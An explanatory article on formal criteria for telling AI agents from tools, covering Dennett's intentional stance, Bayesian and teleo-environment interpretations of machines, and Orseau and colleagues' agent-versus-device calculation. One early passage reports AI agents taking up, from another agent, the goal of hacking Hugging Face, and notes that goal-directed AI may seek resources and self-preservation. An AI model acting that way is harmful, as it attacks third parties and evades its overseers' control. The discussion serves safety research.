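# Formal criteria for telling AI agents apart from AI tools

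## What separates an agent from a tool, and what a formal criterion must do

In artificial intelligence and philosophy, an agent is a system whose behaviour aims at goals. A tool, or device, is a system better understood as responding to inputs than as pursuing goals. A person looking for a parking space is an agent, and a pocket calculator is a tool. Thermostats, game-playing programs and language models (neural networks that learn to continue text) are harder to place, and researchers have tried to settle such cases with exact criteria. The main approaches are the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, a probabilistic comparison of agent and device descriptions, a causal definition, a graded measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, and definitions that list several properties.

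Everyday technical usage of "agent" varies too widely to be of much help. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) collects seven definitions that computer scientists published between 1995 and 2024, ranging from anything that can be viewed as sensing and acting on its environment to software that simulates believable human behaviour. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls agents "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether a language model directs its own process and tool use. The title of *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) states a common complaint.

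The distinction between agents and tools matters for AI safety. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) explain in *Discovering Agents* that an AI system that competently pursues a goal may be dangerous, because its behaviour can go badly wrong in situations its designers did not foresee, and because many goals give a system reason to acquire resources and preserve itself. Levine (2026) recalls in *Math for AI safety* that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that another AI agent, not a human, had given them this goal. Some researchers have concluded that developers should build capable AI that is not an agent at all. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed proposal of this kind in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Carrying out such a proposal, or writing a rule to enforce it, requires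 a way to tell whether the finished system is an agent.

### What a criterion has to do

A criterion is formal if any two people who apply it to the same description of a system must reach the same answer. It must also leave some systems out, which is hard because, as Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, one can describe any system with outputs as if it had a goal. A rock could be said to have the goal of rolling down a hill, and a broken thermostat that sets every room to 20 degrees could be said to have the goal of 20 degrees. A goal that scores all outcomes equally fits every possible behaviour, because no behaviour does worse by it than any other. This is a classical result in inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer goals from behaviour. So a criterion cannot just test whether some goal fits a system's behaviour. It also needs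 a principle for excluding goals that fit trivially.

A system's output can also happen to be ideal for some outcome that plays no part in why the system produces it. A criterion that measures only how well output and outcome match cannot distinguish this accident from cases where the system produces the output because of the outcome.

Criteria can also differ in the evidence they use. A criterion might use only observed behaviour, or it might also consider how the system would behave if conditions changed, its internal workings, or the training or design that produced it. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) consider observed behaviour a poor guide. The best player at a poker table may lose through bad luck, and two systems that behave alike may work quite differently inside. The other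 kinds of evidence are harder to gather, and outsiders may have no access to them for a commercial AI system.

Finally, a criterion should identify the decision-makers rather than assume them in advance. In an economics textbook, readers are told which entities make choices and what they value. A large AI system has no such labels, and each of its parts may look like a mere component while the whole system pursues a goal.

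### The concepts behind the criteria

In an example from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), a mouse stands in the middle of three squares in a row. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be in the left or right square, and the mouse sees where it is and steps left or right. This example is enough to introduce nearly all the concepts that the criteria share.

The mouse's policy is the rule, possibly random, that maps what the mouse has observed to what it does. "Step towards the cheese" and "always step left" are both policies. Anything with inputs and outputs has a policy, including a calculator, so having one doesn't show that something is an agent. The numbers below are for a mouse that steps towards the cheese four times in five.

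The usual way to represent a goal mathematically is with a utility function, which scores outcomes. Pursuing the goal then means making the score large. If getting the cheese scores +1 and missing it scores −1, the mouse that gets it four times in five has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, compared with 0 for a mouse that steps at random and 1 for one that never errs. Only the ranking of policies matters here, so doubling every score or adding ten to each leaves the same policies best.

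A single step requires no planning, but in a longer row of five squares with the cheese at one end, the mouse must choose again after its first move. The standard model of such a sequence is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states (here, the positions of the mouse and the cheese), a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, and a reward at each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the mouse got there.

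In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), states change as they do in an MDP, but the decision-maker receives only observations that carry some information about them. MacDermott and colleagues also give a version in which the mouse knows neither its own position nor the cheese's, and can only smell which direction the cheese is in. If the smell sometimes misleads, a mouse that remembers earlier sniffs will do better than one that relies on the latest. Memory brings no such advantage in an MDP, because the decision-maker observes the state directly.

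An observer watching the mouse considers two hypotheses: that it steps towards the cheese four times in five, and that it steps at random. On five runs the mouse goes towards the cheese four times and away from it once. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to what the observer saw: 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 0.082, for the cheese-seeking hypothesis, and 0.5⁵, or about 0.031, for the random one. The prior is the probability the observer gave each hypothesis beforehand. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior, the probability after the evidence. With equal priors, the cheese-seeking hypothesis has a posterior of about 0.72. If the observer had given it only one chance in ten, its posterior would be about 0.23 after the same runs. Researchers often choose priors that favour simple hypotheses, and a common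 choice halves the prior weight for each additional bit needed to write the hypothesis down.

Entropy measures how unpredictable a random choice is. For options with probabilities *p*, it is the sum of −*p* log *p*. With natural logarithms, a mouse that steps left or right with equal probability has an entropy of 0.69, one that steps towards the cheese four times in five has 0.50, and one that always steps towards the cheese has 0. A mouse that always steps left, wherever the cheese is, also has an entropy of 0. Low entropy therefore shows that a policy is regular, but not whether a goal explains the regularity.

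A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. In the mouse's world, an arrow runs from the cheese's position to the mouse's step, and arrows run from both of these to whether the mouse gets the cheese. An intervention sets a variable from outside, which cuts the arrows leading into it. This mouse steps toward the cheese four times in five. If an observer sees it step left, the cheese is probably on the left, and the mouse gets it with probability 0.8. If an experimenter instead puts the mouse in the left square, its position carries no information about the cheese, and the probability is 0.5. An intervention can also change a rule instead of a value. In Kenton and colleagues' version, ice on the floor makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. An experimenter could make the ice more slippery and see whether the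 mouse's policy changes in response.

### Six test cases

Authors in this field return to a small stock of awkward examples. Six of them serve here as common tests for all the criteria.

- A stone happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, and the water stops.
- A thermostat turns the heating on when a room falls below a set temperature and off when the room is warm enough.
- The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, maps a board position straight to a move, without the search through possible continuations that the full program adds.
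- A reinforcement-learning policy, the product of trial and error under a reward signal, goes on operating after its developers have frozen it, so that nothing it meets from then on can alter it.
- A language model receives one question, writes one answer and stops.
- The same language model runs in a loop, in which surrounding software carries out the actions it proposes, returns the results to it, and keeps a memory that it can consult at later steps.

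The stone comes from Kenton and colleagues, who also discuss the thermostat and the frozen policy. The policy network comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which also considers a thermostat and a stone, although that stone is falling and not blocking anything. The stone in the pipe blocks it by accident, since nobody chose its size to fit. The thermostat has a designer, so it is unclear whether a criterion should consider the device alone or also the process that created it. The frozen policy raises the same question about training. The policy network plays Go at a high level although it only reacts to the current position, which shows that a system can be skilled at reaching an outcome without explicit planning.

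The two language-model cases share every internal parameter, so the difference between them lies in the setup around the model, which engineers call scaffolding or a harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of such setups, describes the loop as five operations around a task: perception, state tracking, reasoning and decision, action, and adaptation to feedback. Bengio and colleagues mention the loop as a hazard for their own proposal, because a user could repeatedly ask a system that only answers questions what an agent would do next and have other software carry out the replies.

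### Three questions that discussions run together

People who disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent may be disagreeing about any of three things.

Accounts differ on whether agency is all-or-nothing or comes in degrees. Levine takes the graded view, on which a thermostat that pursues a temperature has less agency than a chess engine that plans many moves ahead. Abel and colleagues set four conditions (a boundary, being the source of one's own actions, a goal, and adapting behaviour to that goal) and count a system that fails any of them as not an agent, although they allow that someone could develop a graded version. A probability of agency measures an observer's confidence, not a degree of agency. The posterior of 0.72 above means that an observer is fairly confident of one hypothesis about the mouse, not that the mouse seeks cheese to the extent of 72 per cent. Orseau and colleagues'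 probability that a system is an agent also measures confidence. A rule that bans agents could use a probability or a degree only after somebody has chosen a cut-off, which would be a minimum confidence that a system is an agent in the first case and a minimum degree of agency in the second.

Another question is whether agency is a fact about the system or holds only relative to an observer. Orseau and colleagues call it observer-relative, because the answer depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently the observer can apply each style of explanation. The two observers of the mouse, at 0.72 and 0.23, are a mild example, since further runs would bring them together. Abel and colleagues describe a relativity that does not shrink with evidence. An observer must first decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables to use in judging what causes what,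 which goals count as meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. They call these commitments a reference frame and hold that the choice of frame is arbitrary.

Kagan and colleagues object that agency would then be a property of the perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. They propose sorting systems by mechanism instead, according to whether they merely react, also keep an internal state, or also change their own rules of processing. Yet their examples of merely reactive systems include on/off thermostats, while their examples of systems with internal state include "bang-bang" thermostats, and bang-bang control is the engineering term for on/off control. They may have two designs in mind, but the classification seems to depend on how one describes the device, as Abel and colleagues would predict. Abel and colleagues, however, leave open which principles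 for choosing a frame are defensible, and without such principles an interested party could pick the frame that gives the convenient answer. Relativity to a frame is harmless where people can agree on the frame, as they do when they give the speed of a car relative to the road.

The remaining question is whether agency has components that can vary independently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe four graded dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes three others, including persistence in a goal despite obstacles, and treats them as independent of intelligence. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, object to any single scale of autonomy because a robot may need no help on an orderly factory floor but a lot in a crowded public space.

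Whether agency comes in degrees is a separate question from whether it has parts. Abel and colleagues' account has four parts but gives a yes-or-no answer, while maximum entropy goal-directedness is graded and gives a single number for a given goal. For a designer, the question of parts matters most. Bengio and colleagues name three pillars of agency, each a matter of degree: affordances (the range of actions open to the system), goal-directedness, and intelligence. They claim that eliminating any one of them would remove most of the risk of losing control, and they choose to eliminate goal-directedness and restrict affordances while keeping intelligence high. Their plan works only if a builder can remove goal-directedness without losing intelligence.

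## The intentional stance and its formal versions

Daniel Dennett proposed the oldest of the main criteria in 1971. He held that a system is an agent if an observer can predict it well by treating it as one. The fullest statement is *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), a lecture he reprinted in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), and he refined the idea further in *Real Patterns* (1991) and *Intentional Systems Theory* (2009). Others have since given the criterion a mathematical form, and most of their versions test for consistency rather than prediction.

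### Three ways to predict a system

Dennett distinguishes three stances, or strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, an observer works out a system's physical state and applies the laws of nature. A cook does a rough version of this when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. From the design stance, the observer ignores the physics and assumes that the system will work as designed. Anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its dial, without knowing whether it runs on springs or chips. The design stance is riskier than the physical stance because its predictions can fail when something goes wrong, such as the clock's battery running flat.

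The intentional stance is a further shortcut in which the observer treats the system as a rational agent. The observer works out what the system ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its needs or purpose, then predicts that it will do whatever would best satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true. Dennett's standard example is a chess computer. Predicting its moves by tracking its electrons is hopeless, and tracing its program step by step is nearly as impractical, even for the programmer. But a decent player can often guess its next move by assuming that it knows the rules, sees the position and wants to win.

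Beliefs and desires have to be attributed together because neither predicts behaviour alone. Suppose the mouse sees the cheese and steps left. It may want the cheese and believe it is on the left, or want to avoid the cheese and believe it is on the right. An observer can attribute any belief about the cheese to the mouse by changing the desire to match. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, point to the same difficulty in economics, where choices reveal preferences only to someone who already knows what the chooser believes.

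The assumption of rationality connects beliefs and desires to behaviour. Without it, a mouse that wanted the cheese and knew where it was could still do anything. The assumption also helps the observer decide which beliefs to attribute to the mouse. Since the observer can't check what the mouse believes, they start from what a rational mouse in that spot would believe, namely that the cheese is where it can see it. Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downwards when the predictions fail.

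According to *True Believers*, to be a believer is just to be a system whose behaviour the intentional strategy reliably predicts. *Intentional Systems Theory* adds that the predictions must be useful and plentiful. The criterion requires neither consciousness nor any particular kind of inner machinery.

### The lectern and the thermostat

Dennett himself raises the objection that if correct prediction were enough to make something an agent, everything would be an agent. For example, one could treat the lectern in his lecture hall as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This would correctly predict that the lectern stays put.

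Dennett's answer is that the intentional stance adds nothing to what we can already predict about the lectern. Everyone knew that it would not move, and the belief and desire attributed to it were chosen to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the stance yields predictions that no other practicable method supplies. So a system meets the criterion only if the stance predicts it better than other methods do. The stone that happens to block a pipe also fails, because its size and the width of the pipe are enough to predict the blockage.

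The thermostat is a harder case. Dennett follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in granting it a few beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. He then points out that little ties those beliefs to rooms and boilers, since the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank if it were connected to a float and a valve. As the device gains more senses and more things it can do, fewer such substitutions are possible without rebuilding its internal mechanism, until only one interpretation of its states makes sense. Dennett finds no point in this progression at which real belief begins.

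McGregor and colleagues note that some authors count thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, while philosophers such as Fred Dretske and Hans Jonas held that such devices only behave as if they were agents. McGregor and colleagues study what they call "as-if" agency, so they don't need to settle this dispute. Even if thermostats lack something essential to agency, one can still ask in what exact sense they behave like agents.

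### Whether agency is then a matter of convenience

A critic may object that "practicable" means practicable for people. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, summarise Dennett as recommending the intentional stance when it predicts better than the physical stance. Taken literally, this means a person would be an agent to her neighbours but not to a perfect physicist, who could already predict everything from the physical stance.

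*True Believers* imagines Martians who can predict human behaviour from physics alone. They watch a stockbroker order shares and foresee every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But he could have placed the order by telephone or in writing, in many different wordings, with the same effect on the market. Martians who did not see that these different movements amount to the same order would be missing something real. On Dennett's view, the intentional stance reveals an objective pattern in behaviour, although nobody can see that pattern without taking the stance.

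*Real Patterns* explains what makes a pattern objective, using pictures of black and white stripes with varying amounts of random noise. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a dot-by-dot copy, whether or not anyone has found that description. A dot-by-dot copy of a 900-dot picture takes 900 bits. If 1% of the dots are wrong, a short rule for the stripes plus a list of the nine errors, at ten bits each, takes a little over 90 bits. If 10% are wrong, an efficient code for the errors needs about 420 bits, so the description is still less than half as long as the copy. If half are wrong, no code saves anything on average, and no pattern remains. Beliefs and desires work like the rule for the stripes. They describe a person's behaviour briefly and with some errors, and how much shorter the description is does not depend on who gives it.

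This answers the charge that an observer can find agency anywhere, but it leaves the observer some choice. One person may prefer a crude description with many exceptions and another a complicated one with few, and Dennett accepts that both may be describing a real pattern. He also allows that two accounts of someone's beliefs could differ substantially and fit about equally well, with no deeper fact to decide between them. He never says how large the saving must be, so two careful people could apply his criterion to a thermostat and disagree. Orseau and colleagues' Bayesian comparison of agent and device descriptions is one way to make the criterion quantitative.

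### The lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block objects that we can predict a system well by treating it as a thinker even if nothing inside it deserves to be called thought. He imagines programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour and choose one reply for each point in each conversation. The machine looks up what its partner has typed so far and prints the stored reply. Anyone who treats it as an intelligent speaker will predict it as well as they would predict a person. Block concludes that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster and that any intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.

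The usual reply is that the table would be too large to exist. If each of twenty turns allowed only a thousand sensible remarks, the table would need 10⁶⁰ conversations, and the Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms. At the end of *True Believers*, Dennett makes the related argument that a finite brain can cope with endless new situations only because it has some compact and extendable way of representing the world. On this reply, anything in the physical world that keeps up a conversation must be doing more than looking up answers. Block can accept all of this, because his claim is about what intelligence is, and a machine can be a counterexample to a definition even if no one could build it.

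The objection also applies in practice, because people do build such tables for narrow domains. Chess programs use databases that store the result of every position with seven or fewer pieces. A program that consults one plays these endings perfectly, and an opponent who assumes that it wants to win and knows how will predict its moves very well. All the searching happened earlier, when somebody compiled the database. Dennett could reply that such a program is an agent only within a tiny domain and that his criterion requires more plentiful predictions. That is a fair point about the program's range, but the criterion still cannot distinguish stored answers from worked-out ones. A criterion that could would have to take into account the system's internal workings or how it was created.

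### Reading a machine as having beliefs

Biehl and Virgo do consider the system's internal states. They assume that the observer already knows exactly how these states change, which they admit is a strong assumption. Their test is therefore whether the observer can interpret the states as beliefs and goals in a way that never contradicts what the system does, rather than how well the observer can predict it. This work builds on *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021), which deals only with beliefs.

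A machine, for Virgo and colleagues, is a set of internal states, a set of possible inputs, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and input. A reading of the machine adds two things. The interpretation map assigns each internal state a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the hidden states of some outside world. The model says how that world changes and which inputs it produces. The reading is consistent if the beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires whenever the machine changes state. For finite machines this comes to one equation. If input *s* can take the machine from state *y* to state *y′*, then for every hidden state *h*,

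P(*s* and *h*, according to *y*) = P(*s*, according to *y*) × P(*h*, according to *y′*).

The left side is the probability, before the input arrives, that the input will be *s* and that the world will then be in *h*. The last factor on the right is the machine's belief after the input arrives. The equation is Bayes' rule, except that the observer reads the posterior off the machine's new state instead of calculating it.

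One of their examples is a counter that goes up by one on each "plus" input and down by one on each "minus". An observer can interpret it as trying to find out which of two coins produces the inputs, one that lands "plus" three times in four or one that lands "minus" three times in four. In this interpretation, the counter considers the coins equally likely at zero. Each step up triples the odds on the "plus" coin, so its probability is 0.75 at a count of one and 0.9 at a count of two. Bayes' rule gives the same result. At a count of one, the chance of another "plus" is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625, so seeing one raises the probability of the "plus" coin to 0.5625 / 0.625 = 0.9, the belief assigned to a count of two.

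The inputs need not come from a coin. If they came from a switch that somebody flips back and forth, the counter would still be a consistent reasoner, but its beliefs would be false. Virgo and colleagues intend this result, because a system can reason properly in the wrong environment.

The drawback is that the machine's workings do not determine what it believes. If the coins land their favoured way six times in ten instead of three in four, the same counter fits just as well, but at a count of two its belief in the "plus" coin is 0.69 instead of 0.9. Virgo and colleagues describe another machine, which counts each input separately, and read it as estimating the bias of a single coin that could have any bias. It can also be read as judging between the two coins, since that reading needs only the difference between the counts. Suppose both counts start at one and the machine then receives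 three pluses and a minus. On the first reading, it estimates that the coin lands "plus" two times in three. On the second, it is 90 per cent sure that the coin is the one that lands "plus" three times in four. Virgo and colleagues conclude that the internal dynamics cannot determine which reading is correct, though they allow that knowing what a designer intended, or what evolution selected for, might.

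The extreme case is a machine that only records every input in order. For any model of the world and any starting belief, an observer can assign to each record the posterior that follows from it, so the equation holds by construction. The machine therefore admits every Bayesian interpretation. Block's table, whose state is the conversation so far, can be assigned beliefs in the same way. A criterion that examines internal states excludes the table only if it also limits how much of the reasoning can be left to the observer's interpretation.

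Some machines, by contrast, have no interesting reading at all. If every state can follow every other state on every input, the equation requires the belief after a given input to be the same whichever state the machine lands in, so every state must carry the same belief. This depends only on which probabilities are zero. For example, a counter that stops at plus and minus ten has the two-coin reading up to its limits, and an observer might be able to adapt the reading to cover them. If that counter also has a one-in-a-trillion chance of jumping to a random state at each step, no such reading remains. Real hardware and brains are noisy, and the patterns in Dennett's striped pictures remain recognizable under far more noise than this. Virgo and colleagues suggest extending the approach to approximate inference, which would presumably help, but their current equation must hold exactly.

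These machines have beliefs but no goals, which is relevant to whether the parts of agency can exist separately. Virgo and colleagues call a machine together with a chosen interpretation of it a "reasoner". They suggest keeping "agent" for cases where the interpretation also includes deliberate actions and perhaps goals.

### Adding goals

Biehl and Virgo formalize the intentional stance with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), whose rewards represent the goal. They consider Moore machines, which have internal states and produce an output that depends only on the current state. Such a machine can consistently be interpreted as solving a POMDP if two conditions hold. First, each of its states must be assigned a belief about the POMDP's hidden state, and these beliefs must update by Bayes' rule, taking into account the effect of the machine's own outputs. Second, in every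 state the machine must output the action with the highest expected long-run reward under that state's belief. The rewards are part of the interpretation, and the machine never receives them.

A thermostat is about the smallest interesting case. It has two states, "on" and "off", and switches to "on" when its sensor reads cold and to "off" when it reads warm. If we interpret "on" as certainty that the room is cold and "off" as certainty that it is warm, and assume that the sensor is always right, then these beliefs update correctly.

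Suppose the goal is to maximize total reward, where each step in a warm room earns 1, each step of heating carries a penalty of 0.3, and rewards and penalties count for 10 per cent less with each step of delay. With the heater on, the room is warm at the next step nine times in ten. With it off, a warm room stays warm eight times in ten and a cold one warms up one time in ten. Under the thermostat's rule, a warm room is worth about 1.19 more than a cold one in present and future reward. Heating a cold room raises the chance of warmth at the next step by 0.8, which is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.19, or about 0.86, more than the 0.3 penalty. Heating a warm room raises the chance by only 0.1, which is worth about 0.11, less than the penalty. The thermostat's rule of heating only when the room is cold is therefore optimal for this decision problem.

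The thermostat also solves the mirror image of that problem, in which "warm" and "cold" are swapped throughout the model. On this reading, it wants a cold room and believes that its sensor always reports the opposite of the truth and that its heater cools. The behaviour is the same and the mathematics is just as consistent. As with the mouse that might be avoiding the cheese, a strange belief makes up for a strange desire. Dennett would reject this reading because a rational agent in that position ought not to have such beliefs, but Biehl and Virgo deliberately don't require beliefs to match the real surroundings.

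Any deterministic finite Moore machine has a reading of this kind. Let the hidden state of the world be a copy of the machine's own state, and let the reward be 1 whenever the output is the one the machine gives in that state. Under this reading, the machine knows the hidden state and receives every reward. Dennett's lectern also qualifies, as a machine with one state and one output, because its only available action must be the best one. Biehl and Virgo's definition makes precise what it means for a given reading to fit, but the existence of a fitting reading cannot separate agents from non-agents, because nearly everything has one.

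Biehl and Virgo's own example is a less trivial machine, taken from a decision problem that the engineer Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The world has two hidden states, and the machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability of hidden state 1. The machine gives output 1 when this number is below 0.1188 and output 2 otherwise. If the number starts at 0 and the machine receives input 1, the number moves to 0.25, as Bayes' rule gives for that problem, and the output switches to 2. (The threshold is optimal only if the numbers that Biehl and Virgo list as rewards are costs.) The example shows that a machine can satisfy the definition while remaining uncertain about the world, which the thermostat never is.

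Requiring the model to be true would reduce the number of readings. Work on the free energy principle, a neuroscience theory of how a system's internal states come to encode its surroundings, goes in this direction by deriving the model from the system's actual environment. That rules out the mirror-image thermostat, but it also rules out a system that reasons well from mistaken assumptions, which both Virgo and colleagues and Biehl and Virgo want to allow.

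### Behaviour alone

McGregor and colleagues return to Dennett's focus on outward behaviour and drop the internal states. Their mathematics is in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025). They imagine a theorist who knows a system's policy completely, including how the system would respond to inputs it has never received. The theorist looks for a teleo-environment, an imaginary world that takes in the system's actions, sends back sensor readings, and may register a success at each step. The system does not see the successes. A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy has a higher probability of achieving at least one success. If the system's policy is optimal, McGregor and colleagues consider it permissible to attribute to the system the goal of success and a belief that it lives in that world.

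Belief and goal form a single object here, so the theorist cannot vary one while holding the other fixed. The way beliefs change over time shows how closely the two are bound. Suppose the goal is to succeed at least once in two steps. Nine times in ten, the first step succeeds and leads to situation X, where only action A would succeed again. Otherwise it fails and leads to situation Y, where only action B would succeed. The sensors give the same reading in X and Y. Someone who updates on the sensors alone will think X much likelier and choose A, which meets the goal with probability 0.9. Choosing B raises that to 1, because in X the goal has already been met.

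The best policy is therefore the one that would be best if the agent were certain to be in Y. McGregor and colleagues prove more generally that if a teleo-environment is a permissible interpretation now, the same teleo-environment, updated on the sensor readings and on not having succeeded yet, is a permissible interpretation at the next step. They call this way of updating value-laden filtering. They also show that ordinary Bayesian updating is enough if the theorist first rewrites the goal so that success can occur only once, so the same behaviour can be interpreted as pursuing a simple goal with odd beliefs or an adjusted goal with normal ones.

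Every system has a reading, if only because every policy is optimal in what they call the doom environment, where success never happens. That reading is worthless, so they ask which policies are uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment. Their most important result is that these are exactly the deterministic policies, those that involve no chance.

One half of the proof shows that a random policy cannot be the only optimal one. It is a mixture of deterministic policies, and its probability of success is the average of theirs, so if it is optimal, they are too. The other half constructs, for any deterministic policy, a world in which that policy is the only optimal one. This world sends every possible input with nonzero probability and offers an even chance of success at each step until the system departs from the policy, after which success is impossible. Following the policy forever succeeds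 with probability 1, and any departure lowers that probability.

McGregor and colleagues call this a kind of "no-go theorem", and note that attempts to identify agents by distinctive behaviour, such as Orseau and colleagues', have to overcome this difficulty. The result does not refute such attempts, because it concerns only whether a system can be interpreted as an agent. The proof by McGregor and colleagues attributes to a system the belief that it must do exactly what it does or else fail, and they doubt that anyone would find this explanation useful. Their framework does not rank interpretations, and they acknowledge that it leaves out Dennett's idea that the intentional stance works much better for some systems than for others.

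They suspect that the missing piece is bounded rationality, which means judging a system against others with the same limitations. The mouse, for example, steps towards the cheese four times in five. If all policies are allowed, it can't be interpreted as preferring the cheese, because it sometimes steps each way when it can see the cheese, so both steps would have to be equally good. But suppose it is compared only with policies that must give each step a chance of at least one in five, as if the floor were slippery. Within that class it is the only optimal cheese-seeker, and McGregor and colleagues' theorem about updating beliefs still applies.

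Under some other limits, the best policy is random and cannot be interpreted as updating by value-laden filtering. Suppose a driver has to turn off at the second of two identical junctions and cannot remember whether he has passed the first. Always turning and never turning both fail. Tossing a fair coin at each junction succeeds one time in four, and every other rule without memory does worse. In both examples the theorist gets a sensible answer by first deciding what the system could not have done. There is no formula yet for choosing that limit, and if the theorist assumes a strict enough one, almost any behaviour will look like the best available.

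All these approaches judge a system by prediction or consistency, neither of which depends on how the system was trained or whether it can still learn. Freezing a reinforcement-learning policy therefore doesn't change whether it counts as an agent. AlphaGo's policy network counts as an agent on Dennett's criterion, at least in Go, because an observer who assumes that it wants to win will predict many of its moves.

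The teleo-environment criterion classifies language models by how they choose words, which is a poor way to tell agents from tools. Most models draw each word at random from a list of likely ones, and no teleo-environment singles out their behaviour, but some teleo-environment does if engineers set the same model always to take the most likely word. This holds whether the model answers one question or runs in a loop. Dennett's criterion separates those two uses better. Treating a model that answers one question as a rational speaker gives an observer one useful prediction, that the answer will be relevant. Treating the model in a loop as rational gives many, for instance that after a failed test it will look for the error and try again.

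## Agents and devices: comparing two descriptions of the same behaviour

Orseau and colleagues replace Dennett's informal comparison of stances with a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs, works out how probable those outputs would be if the system were a device and if it were an agent, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that it is an agent. The observer must already know what counts as the system and as its inputs and outputs.

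### Two hypotheses about one record

A device, in this formalism, is any rule that gives a probability to each possible next output, given everything the system has received and done so far. The observer does not know which rule a particular device follows, so they consider a whole set of rules and give each a prior weight. The likelihood of the record under the device hypothesis is then a weighted sum, called a mixture:

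M_device = sum over rules *d* of (weight of *d*) × (probability that *d* gives to the outputs).

The agent hypothesis is also a mixture, but the observer spreads the weight over goals instead of rules. The observer can't predict anything from a goal alone, and needs three things to get from goals to probabilities.

The agent description includes an environment model, which gives the probability of each next observation after each action. It can be the true environment or an uncertain model that the agent revises by Bayes' rule as it learns. In the experiments, it is the correct map. Once the observer has fixed the agent's beliefs with this model, only the goal is left to infer.

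The agent description also includes a utility function, which gives the history so far a score between 0 and 1 at each step. The value of an action is the expected total of these scores from then on, with later scores counting for less, assuming the agent chooses as well as it can afterwards. Together, the environment model and the utility function determine the best action at each step, or the actions that tie for best.

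The last is an error rate, ε. Agents make mistakes, so the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The observer does not know ε either, and so averages the probability of the observed actions over all values of ε from 0 to 1. If the agent chose a best action on *k* of *T* steps, the average is 1 / ((*T* + 1) × the number of ways to choose *k* steps out of *T*). This is divided further for each step on which several actions tie for best, and for each mistake that could have been any of several wrong actions.

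Suppose a system with four possible moves makes ten of them, and at each step exactly one move is best for some goal. If all ten were best, the record has a probability of 1/11 under that goal. If one was a mistake, the probability is 1/11 × 1/10 × 1/3, or 1/330. A system choosing each move at random would produce either record with a probability of about one in a million, so a goal can explain a record well even when the system pursues it imperfectly.

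Orseau and colleagues assume that every record comes from either a device or an agent, and they give the two hypotheses equal prior probability. The priors then cancel, and Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | record) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

### The grid-world experiments

The test system is a triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenters choose its moves, and the calculation classifies the resulting path.

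The agent hypothesis has four goals, one for each balloon, with a reward of 1 for reaching it. A device's next move depends only on its last move and on what lies directly ahead: a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons. That makes 24 possible situations and 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic rules. The device hypothesis can also include random rules, and it treats each situation separately. If the system has made the same move all *k* times it has been in a situation, the hypothesis gives that move a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 4) the next time.

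The results are negative log likelihoods, which turn tiny probabilities into manageable numbers. A lower number means that the hypothesis explains the path better.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
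| Switching goals on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the straight path, the likelihoods are e^−18.16, or about 13 in a billion, for a device and e^−11.31, or about 12 in a million, for an agent. Their ratio is e^6.85, or about 940, so with equal priors the odds are about 940 to 1 that the system is an agent, a probability of 0.999. The negative logarithms of the likelihoods, 18.16 and 11.31, can also be read as description lengths, as with Dennett's striped pictures. Dividing them by ln 2 converts them to bits, so encoding the path takes about 26 bits under the device hypothesis and about 16 under the agent hypothesis.

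The device hypothesis easily explains running in circles. A tight loop repeats four situations six or seven times each, and the device formula gives a total of about 18.1, close to the reported figure. The agent hypothesis does worse than blind guessing, which would score 25 × ln 4, or 34.7. The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it still counts as agent behaviour because the blue balloon is so hard to reach that getting there at all makes up for the detours.

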